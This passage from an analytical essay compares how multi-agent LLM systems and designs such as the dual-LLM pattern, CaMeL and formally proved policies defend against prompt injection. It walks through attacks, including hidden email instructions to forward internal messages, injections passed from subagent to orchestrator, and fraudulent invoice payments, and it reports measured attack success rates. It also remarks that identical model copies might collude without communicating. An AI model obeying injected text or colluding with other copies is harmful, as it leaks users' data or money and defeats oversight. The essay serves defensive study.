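Human testers also noticed that the agents preferred web pages optimised for search engines to more authoritative sources such as academic papers. Nobody had attacked the system, but the people who wrote those pages had already influenced what it read. Anthropic responded by adding guidance on source quality.

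For tasks that change files or other data over many turns, Anthropic advises judging whether the agents reached the right final state, with checkpoints along the way for complex work. It reasons, sensibly, that agents can take different valid routes to the same goal. Engineers can still trace the agents' steps to debug failures, but approval no longer depends on those steps.

### A million moves without an error

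*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) presents MAKER, a system that uses contexts nearly as small as Christiano wanted. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure.

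MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. Each call receives the previous move, the current position of the disks and fixed instructions that include a strategy. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which both go to the next call. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, small and cheap even by 2025 standards.

For each move, the system collects answers from several calls until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

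1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose one call in a thousand is wrong. Without voting, the chance of completing the puzzle is 0.999^1,048,575, or about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. The researchers required a lead of k = 3 votes, which at this error rate reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion and the risk of any error over the whole puzzle to about 0.1 percent. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even a much longer task would need only a few more votes per move.

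All of this assumes that errors are independent, but some weren't. A few positions confused the model far more often than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system therefore discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, since a model that writes that much about a simple move is usually confused. This reduced the number of moves for which the first two votes were both wrong.

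MAKER achieves reliability amplification because its voting removes chance errors. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) likewise describes the voting as "stochastic redundancy", meaning repeated random attempts at the same step. MAKER doesn't demonstrate security amplification because the puzzle includes no text from outsiders.

MAKER's nodes come surprisingly close to low-bandwidth overseers. Each of the puzzle's 20 disks is on one of three pegs, so there are 3²⁰ possible positions, or about 3.5 billion. Describing a position takes 32 bits, and the previous move adds at most 7, compared with the 27 bits that Christiano felt pretty safe about for a careful human. Only about a million positions occur on the correct route, and engineers could test the model on every one of them. However, the researchers supplied the strategy and the puzzle already comes in single moves, so nobody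 had to find a clever way to split the task. The researchers also tried a version in which agents vote on how to split a task themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that such systems would be safer in general because people can restrict what each call sees and affects, audit the steps separately, and use small models with less capacity for harm. They also expect that independent agents would find it harder to collude. The first three points are reasonable when a task can be split this far. The fourth is weaker when every agent is the same model, because copies with the same bad tendency could act on it together without communicating.

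The three systems meet the four restrictions to very different degrees:

| Restriction | Recursive Language Models | Anthropic's research system | MAKER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded context | The root starts with a length and a prefix; sub-calls can read about 500,000 characters | Separate contexts, with room for long web pages | Fixed instructions, one position and one previous move |
| A human at every node | No | No; people ask the questions and test the system | No; people supplied the strategy and the steps |
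| Meta-execution against hostile input | A variable serves as a pointer, but calls can read the raw text | References to files save tokens; agents read web text directly | None, and no outside text enters |
| Readable intermediate steps | People can read the code and the replies, though there may be thousands | Engineers can trace the agents' steps; evaluation focuses on results | People or a simple program can check every move |

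## What protects current pipelines from hostile text?

A pipeline that reads email or web pages takes in text that anyone could have written, and its models may treat some of that text as instructions. This is called prompt injection, and Anthropic gives an example in its September 2026 safety report on the model Claude Fable 5.1. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent comes across this instruction. In a successful attack, it mistakes the instruction for the user's own and sends the messages out. One such email can go to a thousand inboxes, so the attacker doesn't need to pick a particular victim.

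Models are vulnerable because the user's request and the email reach them as one stream of tokens. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that there is no known reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream and not in another. He named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command.

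Christiano worried about arguments clever enough to corrupt a careful person, but prompt injection can be much cruder. A human secretary who found a stranger's order to forward everything would probably report it. Putting models at the nodes therefore exposed pipelines to attacks that would mostly have failed against humans.

### How an injection travels

Splitting work among agents can spread an injection, because one agent's output is another's input. Willison (2023) warned in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that hostile text could make one model pass the same attack, or a modified one, to the next.

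Suppose a subagent can only search the web, while the orchestrator can also send email. The subagent reads a page containing an instruction to include a certain sentence in any report, and that sentence is an order to email the user's files to an outside address. The subagent can't send email, so it can't carry out the order. But if it copies the sentence into its report, the orchestrator receives the order from its own subagent and can carry it out. If the pipeline has a shared notebook, the sentence can also stay there and be read by agents that start work hours later.

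Splitting a task among agents can also limit an attack. If a subagent can only answer "yes" or "no", hostile text may cause it to give a wrong answer, but the subagent can't pass that text on. How far an injection spreads therefore depends on what the messages between agents can contain and what each recipient can do.

Laboratories have measured this spread less thoroughly than attacks on single agents. Anthropic's injection tests attack one agent at a time, and Anthropic reports that its automated audit of model behaviour has "relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers unintended engagement with outside agents' messages under alignment, separately from its prompt injection tests.

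### How often attacks succeed

The best models now resist most known attacks. Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack competitions, selected 1,804 successful attacks that also worked on other models. Anthropic reports that an attacker using these had a 0.1 percent chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0 percent chance with 15. The chance of success within 15 attempts was 9.2 percent against the most robust model from another developer and between 24 and 53 percent against most of the others.

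Anthropic itself warns that a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security. It also used attackers that improve through practice, with these results for Fable 5.1:

| Test | Attempts that succeeded without injection safeguards | Attempts that succeeded with them |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer through its screen, adaptive attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing, attacks developed on an older Claude model | 2.64% | 0% |
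| Coding, earlier adaptive attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The safeguards are probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, a second check also reviewed the model's actions.

In the last row, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 tasks and still succeeded at least once on 36 of them, compared with 38 without the probes. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because the attacker had trained on the same 40 tasks. Real attackers rarely know their target so well, and repeated attempts may expose them.

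All the successful attacks in that row hit an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a filter suspects a request involves hacking. No attack worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The security of a pipeline that mixes models can likewise depend on which model reads the hostile page. Price is a poor guide to choosing that model. With extended reasoning on and no probes, the stronger attacker succeeded in 91 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 19 percent against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

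Repeated attacks can succeed even when single attempts usually fail. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, while it operated a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others.

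An attacker can also try each of many targets once. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, an email that a million agents read would compromise about a thousand of them. This is why Willison says that in application security "99% is a failing grade". Published defences have often done poorly against determined attackers. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work that got past twelve recent ones.

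### A planner that never opens the mail

Willison's 2023 proposal assumes that the model that reads hostile text will sometimes obey it. He therefore uses two models. The privileged one, here called the planner, takes the user's request and can use tools such as email. The quarantined one, here called the reader, processes untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, carries data between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

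1. The planner requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1.
2. The planner requests a summary of VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text into the reader's prompt.
3. The reader writes the summary. The controller stores it as VAR2 and tells the planner only that it is ready.
4. The planner asks the controller to display VAR2, and the user sees the summary.

The planner handles the names VAR1 and VAR2 but never receives the text they stand for, much as a node in meta-execution can pass BLUE along without opening it. The reader, however, receives the entire email. Meta-execution was supposed to protect every node from such exposure, but Willison accepts it for the reader and limits what the reader can do.

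Willison allows one exception to the rule that the reader's output never reaches the planner. If the reader has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planner. For any other output from the reader, and anything further models produce from it, the planner receives only a variable name.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner makes the whole effort useless. An attacker can also use the summary to deceive the user, for example by persuading them to copy private data into a hostile website.

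Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) identified another gap. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner never reads the notes, so nothing in them can change its plan. But the reader has to find the address, and a hostile line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The planner then sends the document to the attacker without ever seeing the address.

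### What CaMeL adds

The system in that paper, CaMeL, keeps the planner and the reader and adds a record of where every piece of data came from. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. Suppose the user wants to remind Bob of a meeting, and Bob's address is in the latest email. The program fetches that email, has the reader extract the address, and sends the reminder there. The reader's reply must have the form of an email address, so it can't be a paragraph of instructions.

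A custom interpreter runs the program one operation at a time and gives each variable tags, called capabilities, that record where its data came from and who may read it. The address counts as untrusted because it came from an email, and strangers can send email. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. Fetching the last email is always allowed, while sending one may require a trusted recipient. If the recipient isn't trusted, the system can ask the user.

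The reader's task is easier than the planner's, so a smaller model can do it, possibly on the user's own computer. In that case, the company that runs the planner never sees the contents of the user's mail.

Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on tasks under attack, but they don't claim to have solved prompt injection. Somebody has to write and update the policies, and every payment or message that the policy doesn't cover either fails or interrupts the user. Users who are asked too often will approve requests carelessly, like the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who let through most of the dangerous commands. Even experts make such mistakes. Willison mentions a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

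A strict policy can also block the user's task. Dongol modelled a small planner-and-reader agent with CaMeL-style tags and found that it was secure against leaks but blocked even the honest reply the user wanted. The model is too simple to show how many everyday tasks CaMeL would block, but it shows why a low rate of successful attacks is weak evidence for a defence unless the evaluation also counts completed tasks.

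Several later systems try to reduce these drawbacks or close remaining gaps. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues that researchers should judge such defences by how much an agent can do on its own, and presents a planner designed for both autonomy and task completion. *SPA* (2026) applies the approach to agents that persist from one request to the next. It also describes ACE, which hides the names and descriptions of installed tools from the planner, because whoever wrote a tool's description could use it to influence the plan. *PlanGuard* (2026) uses an isolated planner to produce a reference set of actions, then checks the agent's actions against it. No attack on the InjecAgent benchmark succeeded against PlanGuard, but the caution about known attacks applies here too.

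### Paying the invoices

Suppose an assistant gets the request "Pay the invoices in my mailbox". Two emails contain genuine invoices. A third, from a stranger, tells the assistant to pay $4,000 into an account.

A single agent reads all three emails and has access to the payment tool. If it treats the stranger's text as an instruction, it makes a third payment. Only the model's training and any filters around it can prevent this.

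With a planner and a reader, the attack goes differently:

1. The planner sees only the user's request. It writes a program that asks the reader whether each email is an invoice and, if so, for the amount and the account number. The program then pays each amount into the corresponding account.
2. The reader opens the stranger's email. It can't make a payment, so it can't simply obey.
3. If the reader answers that the email isn't an invoice, the attack ends there.
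4. If the email misleads the reader into reporting an invoice for $4,000 with the stranger's account number, the program pays it.

The design would have stopped an order to forward the mailbox, because the program has no step that sends email. But the program does have a payment step, and the stranger only needs to supply the details. CaMeL could stop this payment too. Its interpreter records that the account number came from an email, and the policy might allow payments only to accounts in the company's supplier records. The stranger's account isn't there, so the system would refuse the payment or ask the user.

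*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an easier invoice task, in which an agent finds this month's invoices among some files and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and returns only a yes or no on whether it contains an invoice. A hostile file could be wrongly included, but the attacker could have achieved the same by sending a real invoice. The design is safe because the files never determine where anything is sent. An assistant that pays invoices would also need a source for the payment destination.

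In full meta-execution, the first node would start with pointers to the user's request and to the mailbox. Other nodes would split the stranger's email until each held a word or a number, and one would report that SENDER wants the assistant to pay AMOUNT into ACCOUNT. Another node would then have to decide whether this is an invoice. It might ask whether the email mentions anything the user bought, find that it doesn't, and answer no. The group would have received the order to pay as a fact about what a stranger wants, without any node reading it as an order.

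This depends on the nodes splitting the question well, and nobody has tested it on such a task. It also lacks CaMeL's second line of defence, a separate rule that would prevent the payment if the nodes got the answer wrong.

### A false account number

Hostile text may contain no instructions. For example, an invoice might arrive for work the user did commission, with the right amount and supplier's name but the attacker's account number.

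A single agent that ignores every injected instruction will still pay an invoice that lists an attacker's account number, because the user asked it to pay invoices. A filter that looks for hidden instructions won't flag the invoice, because it contains none. In the planner-and-reader design, the planner writes a sensible program and the reader copies the account number correctly, so both work as intended, but the money still goes to the attacker.

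Meta-execution does no better by splitting the text. The node that holds the digits can't detect that they are wrong. It might even be worse off than a person reading the whole email, who could notice that the writing doesn't sound like the supplier. The group can catch the fraud if a node compares ACCOUNT with the account number on last month's invoice, but so can any other design with access to that invoice.

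CaMeL with a policy based on supplier records still stops the payment, and it doesn't matter how convincing the email is, because the check never consults the email. But if the policy accepts any account number that the reader extracts, CaMeL pays the attacker too. The four designs compare as follows:

| Design | A stranger's email orders a payment | An expected invoice gives a false account number |
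|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Pays if the model obeys | Pays |
| Planner and reader without permission checks | Pays if the reader reports the order as an invoice | Pays |
| CaMeL, with payments limited to recorded accounts | Refuses or asks the user | Refuses or asks the user |
| Full meta-execution | Refuses if the nodes judge the request correctly | Pays unless a node checks another record |

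The protection therefore depends mostly on the supplier records, and the attacker's next target is whatever keeps them up to date. An email saying that a supplier has changed banks might get the false account number into the records before the invoice arrives. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) raises the general problem that systems such as CaMeL give guarantees relative to existing policies, and somebody has to decide where those policies come from.

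New suppliers have no record. If the system asks the user to approve the account, the user sees the same false account number the reader saw. Approval helps only if the user checks that number elsewhere, for instance by calling the supplier on a phone number that didn't come from the email.

### What the proofs cover

Dongol's work lets us state precisely what some of these defences guarantee. He compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same permission checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it about the user's private data that they couldn't learn from the reference agent.

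This allows for disclosures the user intended. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The injected instruction "send your calendar" works, but the attacker gains nothing, because a meeting request would have produced the same calendar. If an injection makes the assistant also send a password-reset code, the assistant is insecure, because no email would have made the reference agent send the code.

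Dongol applied this standard to 25 small example agents, with computer-checked proofs. An agent with a planner and a reader but no tags leaks data. With CaMeL-style tags, the example agent is secure however the attacker corrupts the reader's answers, as long as the attacker can't see the agent's requests. The tags also have to cover the plan's decisions. In another example, the agent leaks data because its plan does different things depending on a tagged answer.

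He also proves that a simple rule prevents leaks. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the system permanently removes every tool that an injection could use. This works for any plan, if each injection triggers only one tool call and the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their exact timing. Removing the tools later can fail, because the model may obey the hostile text in the meantime. A system that refuses every action is perfectly secure by Dongol's standard, but an assistant that pays invoices must use its payment tool after reading the mail, so this rule would prevent it from doing its job.

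Approvals are also safer when they specify the exact action. If Alice approves "one message", an injected message can go out first and use up her approval, so her own is never sent. Approving the exact text and recipient avoids this. The same reasoning should apply to payments. An attacker could use an approval for "one payment" to send money elsewhere, but not an approval for $1,200 to a particular account, unless that account is the false one.

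Dongol's proofs cover only data leaks, so they don't rule out a payment to the wrong person that reveals no private data. They don't cover systems with several agents either. The proofs also require the agent to have a plan before it reads anything untrusted. Anthropic's research system has no such plan, because its lead agent decides what to do next after reading what the subagents found. That freedom is much of what makes such a system useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept less freedom and recommend agents built for particular applications, because they doubt general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models.

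### Protecting actions and protecting judgement

Christiano's security amplification was meant to make a group's conclusions hard to corrupt, regardless of what the group then did with them. CaMeL lets the model that reads untrusted text reach any conclusion, but restricts what the system can do as a result. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly places CaMeL among the defences that control the effect of an agent's tool calls on its environment.

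A great advantage of restricting actions is that people can prove things about the restrictions. Dongol assumes that the attacker decides which text the model obeys, which largely avoids Wei Dai's problem of formally stating how clever the attacker may be. The proof then has to cover only the plan and the permission checks, which are ordinary software. Christiano's scheme never came close to such a guarantee.

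Restricting actions doesn't help when the user wants the answer itself. A hostile study can mislead the reader that summarises it, and the summary can mislead the doctor who asked for it, without any forbidden action. In the email assistant that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss, the reader may draft a reply that the planner never sees. The draft can still contain private data from the reader's input, or a new injection aimed at the user's colleagues.

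Some designs also limit what the reader can output, which brings them closer to Christiano's low-bandwidth nodes. For a coding assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a reader convert untrusted documentation into a strict format, with names of at most 30 characters. Thirty arbitrary lowercase letters can carry 141 bits, more than the 100 that Christiano already considered unsafe, while a yes-or-no answer carries one bit. Limiting the output protects the model that receives it, but the reader still sees the whole document and can get the answer wrong.

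The similarity to Christiano's ideas is no evidence that the newer designs came from them. Willison's 2023 proposal doesn't mention Christiano, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't cite him. Willison traces CaMeL's methods to capabilities and data-flow analysis, which are established ideas in computer security.

One of the patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe partly protects a group's judgement. A separate reader handles each document, and ordinary code combines the answers in a way that tolerates a few false ones. Suppose 11 readers each check a different source to see whether a supplier has changed banks, and the code takes the majority answer. An attacker who controls one source changes one vote and needs five more for a majority. Unlike voting among copies that read the same text, this makes the group harder to attack than its members, as long as the sources are independent.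 For most invoices, though, the account number can be looked up in only one or two places.
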